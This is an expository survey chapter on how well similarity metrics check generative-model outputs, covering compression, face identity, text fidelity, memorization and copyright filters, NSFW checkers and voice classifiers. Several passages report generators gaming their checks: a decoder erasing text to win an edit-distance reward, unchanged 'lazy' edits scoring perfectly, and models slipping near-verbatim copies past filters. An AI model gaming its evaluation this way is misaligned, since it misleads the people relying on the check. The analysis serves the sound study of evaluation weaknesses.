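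Sargent and colleagues collected human judgments on 5,401 pairs of compressed pictures by asking which was more similar to the original. LPIPS agreed with people 92.3 percent of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a vision-language model, 83.8 percent. A single rater agreed with the others only 72.2 percent of the time, which the researchers attribute to the small differences between the pictures. But the raters judged overall similarity and weren't asked to read a sign or identify a face, so even perfect agreement with them would not show that such details had survived.

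The vision-language model was also inconsistent when comparing nearly identical pictures. In one example it preferred whichever picture came second, and gave detailed visual reasons both times. To reduce this inconsistency, the researchers asked about each pair in both orders, repeated the process three times, and kept only the pairs where the model agreed with LPIPS. The decoder trained on these choices got a slightly higher rating from people than one trained on LPIPS alone. The difference implies that people would prefer its pictures about 53 percent of the time under heavy compression and 51 percent under lighter compression.

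They then tried to protect text directly. The vision-language model read the words in the original and in the decoded picture, and the decoder got a higher reward the fewer letters had to change to turn one into the other. The decoder learned to erase the text. If a sign reads "EXIT", a blank sign is four changes away and a sign with seven wrong letters is seven changes away, so leaving the sign blank got a higher reward than a bad attempt. Training a generator to improve a score had again exposed a flaw in the score, even though this one measured the right property.

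Similarity checks face a similar problem when image editors alter pictures of people. An edit may change someone's expression or surroundings, but the picture must still show the same person. The usual check is the cosine similarity between face-recognition embeddings of the original and edited faces. Developers train face-recognition networks to recognise a person despite poor lighting or blur, so they ignore some differences that people notice.

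*MYSTIQUE* (2026) gives an example from face swapping, which puts one person's face on another person's performance. InSwapper, an existing program, kept most of the performer's jawline, yet its results had a similarity of 0.715 with the person they were supposed to show. Raters who compared them with results from the paper's own method preferred the latter in 98 percent of trials. That is strong evidence about which program is better, but it doesn't show how many of InSwapper's faces people would reject if seen alone.

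For edits that change a facial expression, *FED-Bench* (2026) found that metrics applied to the face agreed with people's judgments of identity only 54 to 66 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. It also points to "lazy editing", since an editor that returns the photo unchanged gets a perfect identity score. A check that the output stays close to the original therefore needs a second test of whether the editor made the change.

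*Resolving the Identity Crisis in Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) reports a better result for face embeddings. Its 25 participants saw pairs of generated group pictures and chose the one whose faces looked less alike. The average cosine similarity between the face embeddings correlated with their choices at 0.91. But the study used only 22 pairs, all comparing the same two generators, whose scores fell into separate clusters. Telling a varied group from a group with nearly identical faces is also much easier than deciding whether an edited face still shows the same person.

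Average scores can also hide failures. If one editor scores 0.6 on every picture and another scores 0.9 on half its pictures and 0.3 on the rest, both average 0.6. But with a threshold of 0.5, the first always passes and the second passes half the time. *Persistent Identity Preservation in Generative Image Models* (2026) therefore reports the share of outputs above a threshold as well as the average. This reveals unreliable editors, but it doesn't show that people would choose the same threshold.

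A developer who doesn't measure identity may lose it without noticing. *When the Edit Changes the Patient* (2026) tested three methods that edit pictures of a patient's retina while the eye is supposed to stay the same. When the researchers chose settings only for realism and successful edits, readers judged one method's pictures to show a different eye more often than the same eye. Choosing settings with identity in mind led to gentler edits, which preserved the eye better and only slightly reduced realism and editing success. For the other two methods, readers judged identity about as well as they did with pairs of real pictures.

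### AI systems that imitate people

Some proposals for safe AI involve training a system to act as a person would, in the hope that it will be about as safe as the person. This approach also keeps outputs close to a reference, in this case human behaviour. But copying everything a person does is wasteful, because much of it has no bearing on the task. In *Selective similarity metrics for imitation*, Jessica Taylor, writing as jessicat (2016), suggested scoring an imitator more heavily, or only, on the aspects of behaviour that matter to the task.

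The simplest example concerns a person who answers a question with a number. The imitator learns a bell curve with average μ and variance σ² that makes the person's past answers x₁ to xₙ as probable as possible, and then answers by drawing a number at random from the curve. The best fit is

μ = (1/n) Σ xᵢ and σ² = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − μ)²

The imitator therefore reproduces only the average and spread of the person's answers. Statisticians call this moment matching.

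An imitator can get a perfect score and still give wrong answers when a case has two possible answers. Suppose a doctor prescribes either nothing or 10 mg of a drug, each half the time. The average and standard deviation are both 5 mg. An imitator with a perfect score would prescribe between 0 and 10 mg about 68 percent of the time, usually a dose the doctor would never choose. It would prescribe more than 10 mg in 16 percent of cases and a negative amount in another 16 percent.

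Taylor's second example extends the idea to sequences of actions. The imitator uses the person's actions to estimate a reward function, which assigns a value to each situation. It then acts like a somewhat erratic agent pursuing that reward. It should end up in the same kinds of situation about as often as the person, but it may get there by a different route.

A developer can also add scores together. Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster does best, on average, by reporting the true probabilities. The sum of two proper rules is also proper, so a developer can combine a score for predicting the person's exact actions with a score for the moments that matter most. A perfect imitator would do best on both, so the weights given to each score matter only for an imperfect imitator, because they determine which mistakes it should avoid first.

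Taylor warns that it is unclear how safe this is, since an AI system that doesn't do a task the way a person would may be acting dangerously. In particular, it could pursue the estimated reward by extreme means that the person would never consider. The proposal includes no experiments. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues later developed a general theory of imitation as moment matching in *Of Moments and Matching* (2021), with limits on how much worse than the expert the imitator can perform. These limits depend on matching the moments that determine performance, so they don't protect against harm that depends on something else.

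### When people's sense of similarity is the wrong standard

For some rules, a metric that agreed perfectly with people about similarity would still be a bad check. Someone could reasonably rate "Take 10 mg" and "Take 100 mg" as very similar, since they differ by one character. If the rule is that the output must keep the original dose, a check can compare the doses directly without measuring similarity.

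Suppose the original instruction is "Take 10 mg in the morning and 20 mg at night". The table compares a similarity score, which is the share of the original's words that a new version keeps, with the correct results of three direct tests. The last, an entailment test, checks whether one text must be true if another is.

| New version | Words kept | Same numbers? | Same dose at each time? | Does the original imply it? |
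|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take 100 mg in the morning and 20 mg at night | 0.91 | No | No | No |
| Take 20 mg in the morning and 10 mg at night | 1.00 | Yes | No | No |
| Take 10 mg in the morning | 0.55 | No | No | Yes |
| Have 10 mg after waking and 20 mg before bed | 0.45 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the last version is faithful, and it has the lowest similarity score. Comparing the numbers misses the swapped doses. The entailment test misses the omission unless it also checks whether the new version implies the original. Comparing the dose at each time classifies all four versions correctly, but only because somebody knew that times and doses were what mattered.

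*Resource for Error Analysis in Text Simplification* (Vendeville, Ermakova and De Loor, 2025) defines fidelity in terms of such facts, each consisting of a subject, a relation and an object, such as "morning dose, is, 10 mg". A simplified text can contradict a fact in the source or lose an important one. Which facts are important depends on the audience, so under this definition, as in Taylor's proposal, somebody has to choose which aspects count.

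Ten people annotated sentences from scientific abstracts that had been simplified with the help of language models. Of 2,659 annotations, 69 percent recorded at least one error, from bad punctuation to false claims. Lost information was the most common error, at 20 percent, and 14 percent of annotations recorded a contradiction of the source. But these figures are rough, because when five people annotated the same sentences, their agreement about errors of information was barely better than chance (a kappa of 0.02).

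The researchers then tested how often automatic detectors rated a randomly chosen faulty sentence as more suspect than a randomly chosen sound one. Guessing would score 0.5. FactCC, a network trained to recognise factual inconsistencies in summaries, scored 0.68. Two programs that generate questions from one text and look for the answers in the other scored 0.51 and 0.52.

BERTScore scored 0.23, far enough below 0.5 to mean that the ranking was mostly reversed, though Vendeville and colleagues interpret it as poor detection. Outputs with strings of random words ranked among the least suspect, so the researchers probably counted high similarity as a sign of error. If so, BERTScore's corrected result is 0.77, the best of all. A crude similarity score can detect garbled text that a test of facts wasn't designed to find.

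BERTScore is poor at detecting false conclusions in fluent text. In *MedMeta* (2026), language models wrote conclusions for medical reviews from either the real evidence or a version that the researchers had negated. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, conclusions from the real evidence had an average BERTScore of 0.855, compared with 0.845 for those from the negated evidence. With o4-mini, conclusions from the negated evidence scored slightly higher.

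Question answering worked better for Agrawal and Carpuat, who gave a question-answering model the same questions as their human readers. The model's ranking of the texts had a correlation of 0.84 with the human ranking, or 0.74 without the worst program. QAFactEval, a metric that writes its own questions, reached at most 0.40, probably because the people who wrote the other questions knew which facts were worth asking about. Even with the human-written questions, the model couldn't reliably separate programs of similar quality.

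Computer programs allow the most direct test because they can be run. Suppose an AI system tidies the code for a cash machine and changes "balance >= amount" to "balance > amount". The two versions differ by one character, and most people would call them nearly identical. But a customer with exactly £50 can no longer withdraw all of it. A version in another programming language might share almost no text with the original and still behave correctly.

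Running both versions on the same inputs ignores all of these differences in appearance, but it checks only the inputs someone chose. Withdrawals of £50 from balances of £80 and £20 give the same results in both versions, and only a test with a balance of exactly £50 reveals the error.

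## How well do similarity checks keep outputs away from what is forbidden?

A stay-away check may have to compare each output with everything the generator must not copy, whereas a stay-close check compares it with only one original. This makes accidental matches much more common. Suppose two unrelated pictures have a one-in-a-billion chance of scoring above the threshold, and that the comparisons are independent. About 1.2 percent of outputs that copy nothing would still match something in a collection of 12 million pictures, and about 86 percent would in a collection of 2 billion. A larger collection therefore needs a stricter threshold, which lets through more real imitations.

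### Copied text and code

The simplest check for copied text blocks any output that exactly repeats a long enough run of the training data. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) reports that GitHub's Copilot, a code-completion assistant, has an option that does this for runs of roughly 150 characters. GitHub had not published the details, so the researchers built and studied a stricter filter of their own.

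Before a language model writes each token, one filter checks whether that token would complete a run of ten tokens on a list taken from the training data. If it would, the model has to pick a different token. The list covers runs that occur at least ten times in 800 gigabytes of text, but it takes up only 1.6 gigabytes because it is stored in a compact data structure called a Bloom filter. A Bloom filter never misses an item on the list, so the model can't produce any listed run, though it occasionally flags a run that isn't listed.

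A filter that blocks only long exact runs of tokens can miss an obvious copy, because people judge the whole passage. Suppose a generator reproduces 50 tokens of a song but changes every tenth one. The longest exact run is nine tokens, so the filter passes it, although 90 percent of the text is the same. The BLEU score, which counts shared runs of one to four words, is 0.76 out of 1.

Models produced near-copies without being asked to. When the filter blocked the exact continuation, they would misspell a word, change the spacing or write "&" for "and", then continue with the memorised text. Copilot's own filter missed similar cases.

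To estimate how much exact matching misses, Ippolito and colleagues gave open models the first 50 tokens of passages from their training data and compared the models' next 50 tokens with the original. With no filter on the models' outputs, they found up to twice as many copies when they counted every continuation with a BLEU score above 0.75 as when they counted only exact matches. They chose 0.75 by looking at examples, and they warn that this threshold probably includes some texts that people wouldn't call copies and excludes some that they would.

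An exact match also doesn't show that the copying is wrong. The study treats leaking someone's address and correctly quoting a president's speech the same way, and some ten-token runs are common phrases. Exact matching is still an easy way to catch undeniable copies, but a company that promises its generator won't reproduce song lyrics needs a broader check.

### Copied pictures

Exact matching works poorly on pictures because cropping or recompressing one changes nearly all of its pixel values. Copy detectors use embeddings instead. Developers train a network to give a picture and its altered versions (such as cropped, recoloured or blurred ones) nearly the same embedding, and to give other pictures clearly different embeddings, even if they show the same subject.

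This task differs from recognising what a picture shows. *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?* (Somepalli, Singla and colleagues, 2022) compared ten networks on ten collections of pictures. The table shows results for SSCD, a network trained to detect copies, and for a version of CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions. The maximum score is 100, and scores are higher when the correct matches come nearer the top of the search results.

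| Task | SSCD | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Find the source of a picture that is half copied | 99.9 | 47.5 |
| Find the source of an object or background pasted into another picture | 67.0 | 20.4 |
| Find pictures from the same category, such as one landmark or product | 31.4 | 62.1 |

A company that used CLIP to look for copies would miss many that SSCD finds, and would also flag images that show the same kind of thing but aren't copies.

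Similarity checks also have trouble with pictures that combine several sources. Suppose a generator takes a car from one photograph and a tree from another. The result can have a cosine similarity of 0.9 with both photographs only if the photographs have a similarity of at least 0.62 with each other, because the angles between embeddings obey the triangle inequality, as in the example of Jamaica, Cuba and Russia. Unrelated photographs usually score lower than that, so the composite can't score 0.9 with both. To address this, Somepalli and colleagues cut each embedding into pieces, compared the corresponding pieces, and used the highest similarity. One piece can then match the car and another the tree.

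The researchers used these tools to look for copies in the output of Stable Diffusion 1.4, an image generator from 2022. They gave it 9,000 captions from its training data and searched 12 million training pictures for the closest match to each generated image. About 170 images, or 1.88 percent, had an SSCD similarity above 0.5, and many of these clearly contained a copied object or background.

This figure is widely cited, but it isn't the rate at which people would judge outputs to be copies. The search covered less than 0.6 percent of the training pictures, so it must have missed copies, but captions from the training data may prompt more copying than ordinary requests do. The researchers also declined to say what level of similarity counts as copying, which they regard as partly subjective, and they did not ask a panel of viewers to check the 0.5 cut-off.

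### Do the scores match people's judgments of copying?

Several newer tools present a similarity threshold as a test of infringement. For example, *AMCR* (2025) defines a generated image as infringing if its similarity to a copyrighted one exceeds a set value. *CopyJudge* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses the same definition but measures similarity with a language model that accepts images instead of an embedding.

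CopyJudge first lists the elements of both pictures, such as composition and colours, then discards the generic ones. Three copies of a model, GPT-4o by default, score how similar the remaining elements are and revise their scores after receiving each other's reasons. Another copy gives the final score. The prompts include pairs of pictures that people have rated, as examples of what people consider similar.

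The researchers tested it on ten cartoon characters and ten artworks. For each, they picked one infringing and one harmless picture from each of three generators, for a total of 30 infringing and 30 harmless pictures of the characters and the same numbers for the artworks. They report accuracy and F1 (a score that combines the share of infringing pictures that were blocked with the share of blocked pictures that were infringing). The number of errors can be calculated from those two figures.

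| Method | Cartoons: false passes | Cartoons: false blocks | Artworks: false passes | Artworks: false blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 distance | 0 | 29 | 0 | 30 |
| LPIPS | 2 | 24 | 9 | 11 |
| SSCD | 0 | 25 | 2 | 4 |
| PDF-Emb, a newer copy detector | 1 | 22 | 7 | 4 |
| CopyJudge | 5 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

L2 distance, the plain pixel comparison, blocked nearly everything because the researchers set each threshold to maximize F1. When a metric doesn't separate the two kinds of picture, blocking everything gives a respectable F1 of 0.67.

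SSCD did well on artworks and badly on cartoons, probably because the rule forbids different things in each case. An imitation of a famous painting usually keeps its composition, which a copy detector is designed to detect. A cartoon character remains recognisable in a new pose against a new background, so a picture can infringe without copying any existing one.

CopyJudge made far fewer errors than any other method on the cartoons and slightly fewer than SSCD on the artworks, but its results on a larger set were weaker. On 4,000 pairs that people had rated from 0 to 5, with 4 or more counting as infringement, it was right 75.7 percent of the time. Judging by the scores of the metrics that blocked almost everything, roughly 27 percent of the pairs counted as infringing, so a check that blocked nothing would have been right about 73 percent of the time. PDF-Emb reached 79.9 percent after training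 on 36,000 pairs from the same dataset.

Liu and colleagues also used CopyJudge's score to rewrite prompts and adjust the generator's starting noise. For cartoons, the average infringement score fell from 0.81 to 0.35. However, CopyJudge both guided these changes and measured their effect, so part of the drop may come from exploiting errors in its scoring.

*Copyright Infringement Risk Reduction via Chain-of-Thought and Task Instruction Prompting* (2025) relies on human raters for its final measure, on the grounds that distance metrics miss obvious infringements and vision-language models flag too many harmless pictures. CopyJudge made the opposite error on the cartoons and artworks, with nine false passes and no false blocks. Whether a judge tends toward false passes or false blocks evidently depends on the threshold and the test pictures as well as the type of judge.

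A more detailed attempt, *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026), has a language model apply criteria from European Union copyright law and the study of narrative. The ten tests usually gave the expected score on pairs the researchers had written to be clearly similar or clearly different. They were less reliable on borderline cases, especially on whether two characters are too alike and whether an imitation is a lawful pastiche. The researchers caution that human experts also disagree about these questions, and that good results on invented examples don't show that the scores would match a court's decision.

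In *Beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) argue that comparing single pairs is the wrong approach for a generator that can produce unlimited outputs. They instead test whether the embeddings of a sample of its outputs and a sample of human works could come from the same distribution. Five to ten pictures in each sample were often enough to detect a difference. In earlier work they cite, people could tell AI-generated art from human art only about 58 percent of the time.

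Mukherjee and Chang's test is useful for assessing the claim that generators merely replay their training data, but it can't replace a check on single outputs. If 2 percent of a generator's pictures were copies and the rest were new, the distributions could differ clearly, and the artists whose work was copied would still have reason to object. Mukherjee and Chang accept that a generator that passes their test may occasionally reproduce a memorised work.

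### What courts ask instead

In United States copyright law, an owner must prove that the defendant copied the work, as well as "substantial similarity". Two photographers who independently take the same view of a bridge can therefore produce nearly identical pictures without infringing. The similarity must also be in the author's particular expression, because copyright doesn't protect ideas, facts or stock elements. Even then, the copying may be lawful as fair use. A judge or jury decides these questions without a fixed threshold for similarity.

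The legal test for similarity can differ greatly from a text metric, as a ruling of 27 October 2025 shows. Authors including George R.R. Martin had sued OpenAI, which asked the court to dismiss their claim that ChatGPT's outputs infringed their books. Judge Sidney Stein refused, relying on two outputs about Martin's novels, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Can’t Nix Claims ChatGPT Outputs Infringe Copyrights* (2025) reports. One was a summary of *A Game of Thrones*, which an exact-match filter could easily pass because a summary need not repeat any long run of the novel's words. Stein still concluded that a reasonable jury could find it substantially similar because it used the novel's setting, plot and characters, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Is Winter Coming for OpenAI?*.

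Stein applied the "more discerning observer" test, as New York courts call it, in which the observer discounts the unprotected elements. Banner Witcoff's *Authors Copyright Battle Against OpenAI Survives Motion to Dismiss* explains that the decision came at the pleading stage, so it settled only whether the claim could proceed, not whether ChatGPT had infringed anything.

Earlier that year, the court had found in another case that summaries of news articles were not substantially similar to the articles. IPWatchdog's *OpenAI Loses Bid to Dismiss Multi-District Class Action Over ChatGPT Outputs* (2025) describes a footnote in which Stein addressed the difference between the two rulings. News articles consist largely of facts, which anyone may repeat, whereas a novelist invents the plot. An embedding might give both kinds of summary a similar score, because it measures how much meaning two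 texts share, regardless of whether copyright protects it.

Lawyers also disagree about where the line should be. In *Copyright Winter is Coming (to Wikipedia?)*, the law professor Matthew Sag calls the ruling an assault on the distinction between ideas and expression, because it suggests that even short summaries of popular fiction are very likely infringing unless fair use protects them. A developer who used lawyers' labels to set a threshold would therefore get different thresholds from different lawyers.

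In October 2026, the Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, filed a brief against the defendants' requests for summary judgment, a decision without a trial. The brief's arguments are about fair use, which cannot be decided by comparing two texts. Disney, Warner Bros. and NBCUniversal were also still opposing an attempt by the image-generator company Midjourney to narrow their copyright case, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*.

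Trademark law is mainly about confusion, which psychologists also distinguish from similarity. A company can object to a mark that misleads buyers about who supplies or has approved the goods. American courts consider how similar the two marks are, along with other factors such as how well known the older mark is, how closely the goods compete, how carefully people buy them, and whether anyone has actually been misled.

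British trade mark law separates similarity from confusion more explicitly. According to Mondaq's *Getty Images v Stability AI Focus on Trade Mark Infringement*, one rule prohibits using an identical mark on identical goods, and another covers similar marks or goods if confusion is likely. Courts judge both from the standpoint of an "average consumer".

Both rules came up in the photo agency Getty Images' case against Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, which the High Court in London decided in November 2025. Some generated pictures contained versions of Getty's watermarks. Orrick's *Pixels at Dawn* (2025) reports that the court found certain iStock watermarks identical to the registered mark, but not the Getty Images ones, whose letters the generator had garbled. According to CMS's *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the court still found confusion likely for Getty Images marks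 from version 2.1, as well as for iStock marks from the first series of models.

The claim of confusion failed for two other versions of the model because Getty had no evidence that anyone in the United Kingdom had generated watermarked pictures with them in real use. Confusion also depended on who saw the watermark. Taylor Wessing (2025) notes that the parties agreed on at least three kinds of average consumer, with different levels of technical skill, depending on whether they downloaded the model, used the developers' version or used a website. Someone who runs the model on their own computer may realise that a watermark is an accident of training, while a casual visitor to a website may think Getty supplied the picture, but a similarity score calculated from the two watermarks would be the same for both people.

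### Banned content

A check for sexual or violent pictures has no single original to compare an output with. The checker released with Stable Diffusion instead uses CLIP, which embeds pictures and phrases in the same space, so a program can compare a picture directly with a phrase describing forbidden content.

The code in Bumblebee, an open-source library that can run the checker, shows how it works. The checker stores embeddings of 17 unsafe concepts, each with a threshold that somebody set by hand. It blocks a picture x if, for any unsafe concept i,

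cos(x, cᵢ) − tᵢ + δ > 0

where cᵢ is the concept's embedding and tᵢ its threshold. The adjustment δ is normally zero. It becomes 0.01 if the picture exceeds the threshold for any of three further "sensitive" concepts, which makes all 17 unsafe thresholds slightly stricter.

Suppose the threshold for one unsafe concept is 0.20 and a picture scores 0.195. The picture passes unless it also triggers a sensitive concept, which lowers the effective threshold to 0.19, so the checker blocks it. Any of the 17 comparisons can block a picture, so the checker blocks more harmless pictures than a single comparison would. If each comparison wrongly flagged 0.28 percent of harmless pictures, independently of the others, the checker would block about 4.7 percent of them.

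That is also the rate that Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024), in *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, found on one collection of ordinary photographs from the web. They ran the checker on three collections that they treated as entirely harmless. It blocked 4.7 percent of the web photographs of people, 1.2 percent of photographs of people in everyday scenes, and 1.1 percent of pictures with no people in them. The rates for the web photographs varied by group:

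| People in the web photographs | Wrongly blocked (%) |
|---|---|
| Women | 5.5 |
| Men | 4.1 |
| Lighter skin | 5.2 |
| Darker skin | 1.6 |
| Children (0–14) | 9.1 |
| Young people (15–29) | 6.8 |
| Adults (30–64) | 4.0 |
| Older people (65 and over) | 5.8 |

The difference between women and men is too large to be due to chance, but it almost disappeared in the everyday scenes, where both rates were about 1.2 percent. The figure for older people comes from only 223 pictures. Leu and colleagues note that the web collection had looser rules for including pictures than the others, so some of the blocked pictures may have been closer to what is forbidden.

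Many of the blocked pictures of children showed babies in nappies or without clothes. The checker also blocked sausages, bananas and doughnuts. The audit suggests that some stored concepts may resemble these shapes, but it couldn't confirm this because the concepts were not public. For the same reason, outsiders can't compare the checker's decisions with the rule it is supposed to enforce.

A classifier trained on labelled examples isn't necessarily fairer. Leu and colleagues tested one that also uses CLIP embeddings but passes them to a small trained network. In the same set of web photographs, it wrongly flagged 18.5 percent of those showing women and 0.7 percent of those showing men.

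*Uncurated Image-Text Datasets* (2023) also reports a gap for the Stable Diffusion checker. Women appeared in 35 percent of the original pictures but accounted for 52 percent of the "unsafe" labels. This is weaker evidence of error, because the comparison doesn't separate wrong labels from correct ones.

Art is also difficult to check because the same nude body can be acceptable in a museum and against the rules elsewhere. *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (2024) found that three classifiers all labelled some artistic nudes unsafe, most often works from before the twentieth century. Two of them made this error significantly more often with pictures of women. The three classifiers also differed in which works they flagged, so one website could allow a work that another blocks under the same written rule.

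Leu and colleagues did not measure false passes, partly because collecting explicit pictures raises ethical problems. *Adversarial Nibbler* (2024) did, using pictures from a project in which people looked for failures of image generators. The Stable Diffusion checker flagged only 40 percent of the pictures that people had marked unsafe. It missed many of them because its stored concepts are mainly sexual, while the project also covered violence and stereotypes. A company that called it a general safety filter would greatly overstate what it checks.

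Newer models also produce false passes. *Red-Teaming NSFW Image Classifiers as Text-to-Image Safeguards* tested classifiers including GPT-4o and Gemini on 36,000 generated pictures with varied contexts. Each classifier missed between 4.1 and 36 percent of the nude and sexual content. The researchers built the set to expose such failures, so miss rates on ordinary requests are probably lower.

Comparing each picture with a permitted concept as well as the forbidden one can improve a concept filter. The filter in *Espresso* (Das, Duddu and colleagues, 2024) does this by measuring where a picture lies between the two. Suppose the forbidden concept is a particular film superhero and the permitted one is "a superhero". A picture of an original character might score 0.24 for similarity to the forbidden concept and 0.28 for similarity to the permitted one. A filter that checked only the forbidden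 concept, with a threshold of 0.22, would block the picture, but Espresso's comparison favours passing it.

This check measures whether a picture is closer to the forbidden concept or to a permitted one, and metrics tend to be more reliable for such comparisons than for absolute scores. Das and colleagues chose the design mainly because it makes it harder to deliberately get forbidden pictures past a filter. But somebody has to choose the permitted concept, and a poor choice can make the comparison meaningless, as when a landscape is compared with "a superhero".

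Espresso is a filter built on CLIP, and its headline results also rely on CLIP. After filtering, CLIP recognised the forbidden concept only about 5 percent of the time, or about 4 percent when the prompts were designed to defeat filters, and pictures of permitted concepts kept about 93 percent of their normal CLIP score. But if CLIP fails to recognise a forbidden character in an unusual pose, the filter may pass the picture and the evaluation may count it as a success. The figures therefore don't measure how often a person would still see the character.

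### Voices and faces

A company can decide in advance which voices its voice generator may use, so a check can compare each output with an authorised voice instead of a huge collection of forbidden ones. OpenAI's 2024 system card for GPT-4o, a model that can speak, describes a classifier that checks whether the speech matches the preset voice the user chose. If it doesn't, the system stops the output. OpenAI wanted this check because, in rare cases during testing, the model had started to imitate the user's own voice.

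In OpenAI's internal tests, the classifier caught every meaningful departure from the preset voice. Its precision, the share of its alarms that were correct, was 96 percent in English and 95 percent in other languages. The test recordings included other preset voices, human speakers, and cases where the model had copied a voice from the prompt. Most of these differ clearly from the chosen preset, so these results don't show that the classifier would detect a gradual drift towards someone else's accent or manner.

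The design also can't detect when an authorised voice sounds like somebody who never gave permission. In May 2024, OpenAI withdrew Sky, one of ChatGPT's preset voices, after many listeners compared it with Scarlett Johansson, who had played an AI system in the film *Her*. Johansson had declined an offer to voice ChatGPT. A classifier that compared Sky's speech with the Sky preset would have passed it.

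The evidence in the dispute concerned three separate questions. Johansson made a claim about confusion, saying that close friends and news outlets could not tell the voices apart. At the request of the broadcaster NPR, a speech laboratory at Arizona State University measured acoustic similarity. It compared Sky with about 600 actresses and found that Johansson's voice was more like Sky's than 98 percent of the others were. About a dozen actresses were still at least as close, and the laboratory's models often ranked Anne Hathaway and Keri Russell above Johansson. OpenAI made a claim about origin, saying that Sky was the natural voice of another actress, whom it had cast before contacting Johansson. That could be true whatever the acoustic comparison found.

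How one voice came to resemble another can matter in law. In 1988, a federal appeals court in California allowed Bette Midler to sue Ford over an advertisement in which a singer deliberately imitated her voice. A similarity score cannot show whether an imitation was deliberate. A strict threshold could also stop actresses from licensing their own voices if they happen to sound as close to Johansson as Sky did.

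Face matching raises the same problem of permission. In October 2025, YouTube began giving creators in its partner programme a tool to search for videos that may show their faces. Creators verify their identity with a document and a short video of themselves, then review the matches and decide whether to request removal. YouTube warned that the results might include genuine clips of the creator. Even a perfect face matcher would return those clips, because it checks whose face appears in a video, not whether the video is fake.

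## What makes a similarity check more reliable?

A company with an unreliable similarity check can retrain the metric on human judgments, make it harder to fool through deliberate searches, set a better threshold, or have people review some of the outputs. Each remedy corrects different errors, so a check that has had only one still makes the errors the others would correct.

### Training on human judgments

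In *Human alignment of neural network representations*, Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) found that the size and design of vision networks had almost no effect on how often they matched people's odd-one-out choices. The correlation between that agreement and accuracy at classifying photographs was only 0.099. Agreement rose substantially when the researchers used human choices to learn a transformation of the networks' embeddings.

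The transformation multiplies every embedding x by the same matrix W, which can stretch some directions and shrink others. The similarity of two pictures is the dot product of their transformed embeddings. The formula used for TPIPS, with τ set to 1, turns the three similarities into a predicted probability that people leave out each picture. Training adjusts W to maximize the predicted probability of the choices people made.

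Suppose the first number in an embedding represents "animal" and the second "green and leafy texture". A lizard on a branch has the embedding (1, 1.5), a fern (0, 1.5) and a dog (1, 0). The dot products are 2.25 for lizard and fern, 1 for lizard and dog, and 0 for fern and dog, so the model gives the fern a 21 percent chance of being the odd one out. If people keep choosing the fern, training will stretch the first direction and shrink the second. Doubling the first number and halving the second raises the fern's chance to 95 percent. The same transform W applies to every picture, so other animals also move away from other plants.

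Fitting W to human choices alone also damages the fine detail in the embeddings, because the choices contain little information about it. They come from the THINGS dataset, which covers 1,854 different objects, so they mostly concern broad categories. In *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues, 2023), only 12.2 percent of 50,000 photographs kept the same nearest neighbour after the transformation. Such a metric could be much less useful to a company looking for copies.

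The researchers' solution, called gLocal, minimises

(1 − α) L_global + α L_local + λ ‖W − cI‖²

L_global is the error in predicting human choices, and L_local is a penalty for changing which pictures are close to which. The last term keeps W near a simple rescaling of the original embeddings (c is the average of W's diagonal entries and I is the identity matrix). gLocal preserved the nearest neighbour of 76.3 percent of photographs and kept almost all of the gain in human agreement. One version of CLIP rose from 46.7 to 60.1 percent on the odd-one-out questions, which is roughly two thirds of the way to the best possible score of about 67 percent.

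Human choices are expensive to collect, so *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) used a network to imitate them. The researchers first fitted this "teacher" network to the human choices in THINGS, including how uncertain people were about each one. They used the teacher to answer odd-one-out questions about a much larger collection of photographs, then trained other networks to reproduce its answers. To test the results, they collected new choices from 473 people.

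| Question | Networks before (%) | Networks after (%) | One person against the majority of the others (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures from broadly different categories | 36.1–57.4 | 65.7–68.6 | 61.9 |
| Pictures from one category | 46.0–62.9 | 58.9–62.9 | 65.9 |
| Two pictures from one category, one from another | up to 93.7 | up to 93.2 | 89.2 |

On broad categories, the retrained networks matched the majority more often than a typical person did. The second row is more relevant to most checks, because an output and its reference usually show the same kind of thing. In that row, the best network scored no higher than before retraining, and every network remained below the human figure.

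These networks still give any two pictures one fixed similarity. Born and colleagues used a context picture to reweight the embeddings, and tested this method on three of the retrained networks. Further training without the context brought agreement with people to between 58.5 and 59.8 percent, and adding the context raised it to between 67.2 and 68.7 percent. The paper's headline gain of "up to 15%" is relative and equals about nine percentage points. Only one person answered each question, so the study has no direct measure of how often people agree with each other to compare with these scores. A similarity check could use this method with a context picture that emphasizes the kind of similarity its rule is about, but a user who could choose that picture could also influence the score.

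Retraining on odd-one-out choices, like the fine-tuning behind TPIPS, improves ranking but doesn't set a threshold. It also provides almost no protection against a deliberate search for inputs the metric gets wrong. When Croce and colleagues tuned a version of CLIP on the human choices in NIGHTS, its agreement with people rose from 87.2 to 95.4 percent. When they searched for faint changes to the reference picture that would lower this agreement, it fell to zero with or without the tuning.

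### Hardening the metric

One defence is to make the metric look at each pair of pictures in many ways. E-LPIPS, by Kettunen and colleagues, applies the same random combination of shifts, flips, colour changes and shrinking to both pictures, measures their LPIPS distance, and averages over many such combinations:

d_E(x, y) = E[ d(T(x), T(y)) ]

T is the random transformation and E is the average. Faint noise that exploits one exact arrangement of pixels usually stops working when the picture moves or changes colour, so a search has to find a change that works for nearly all the transformations.

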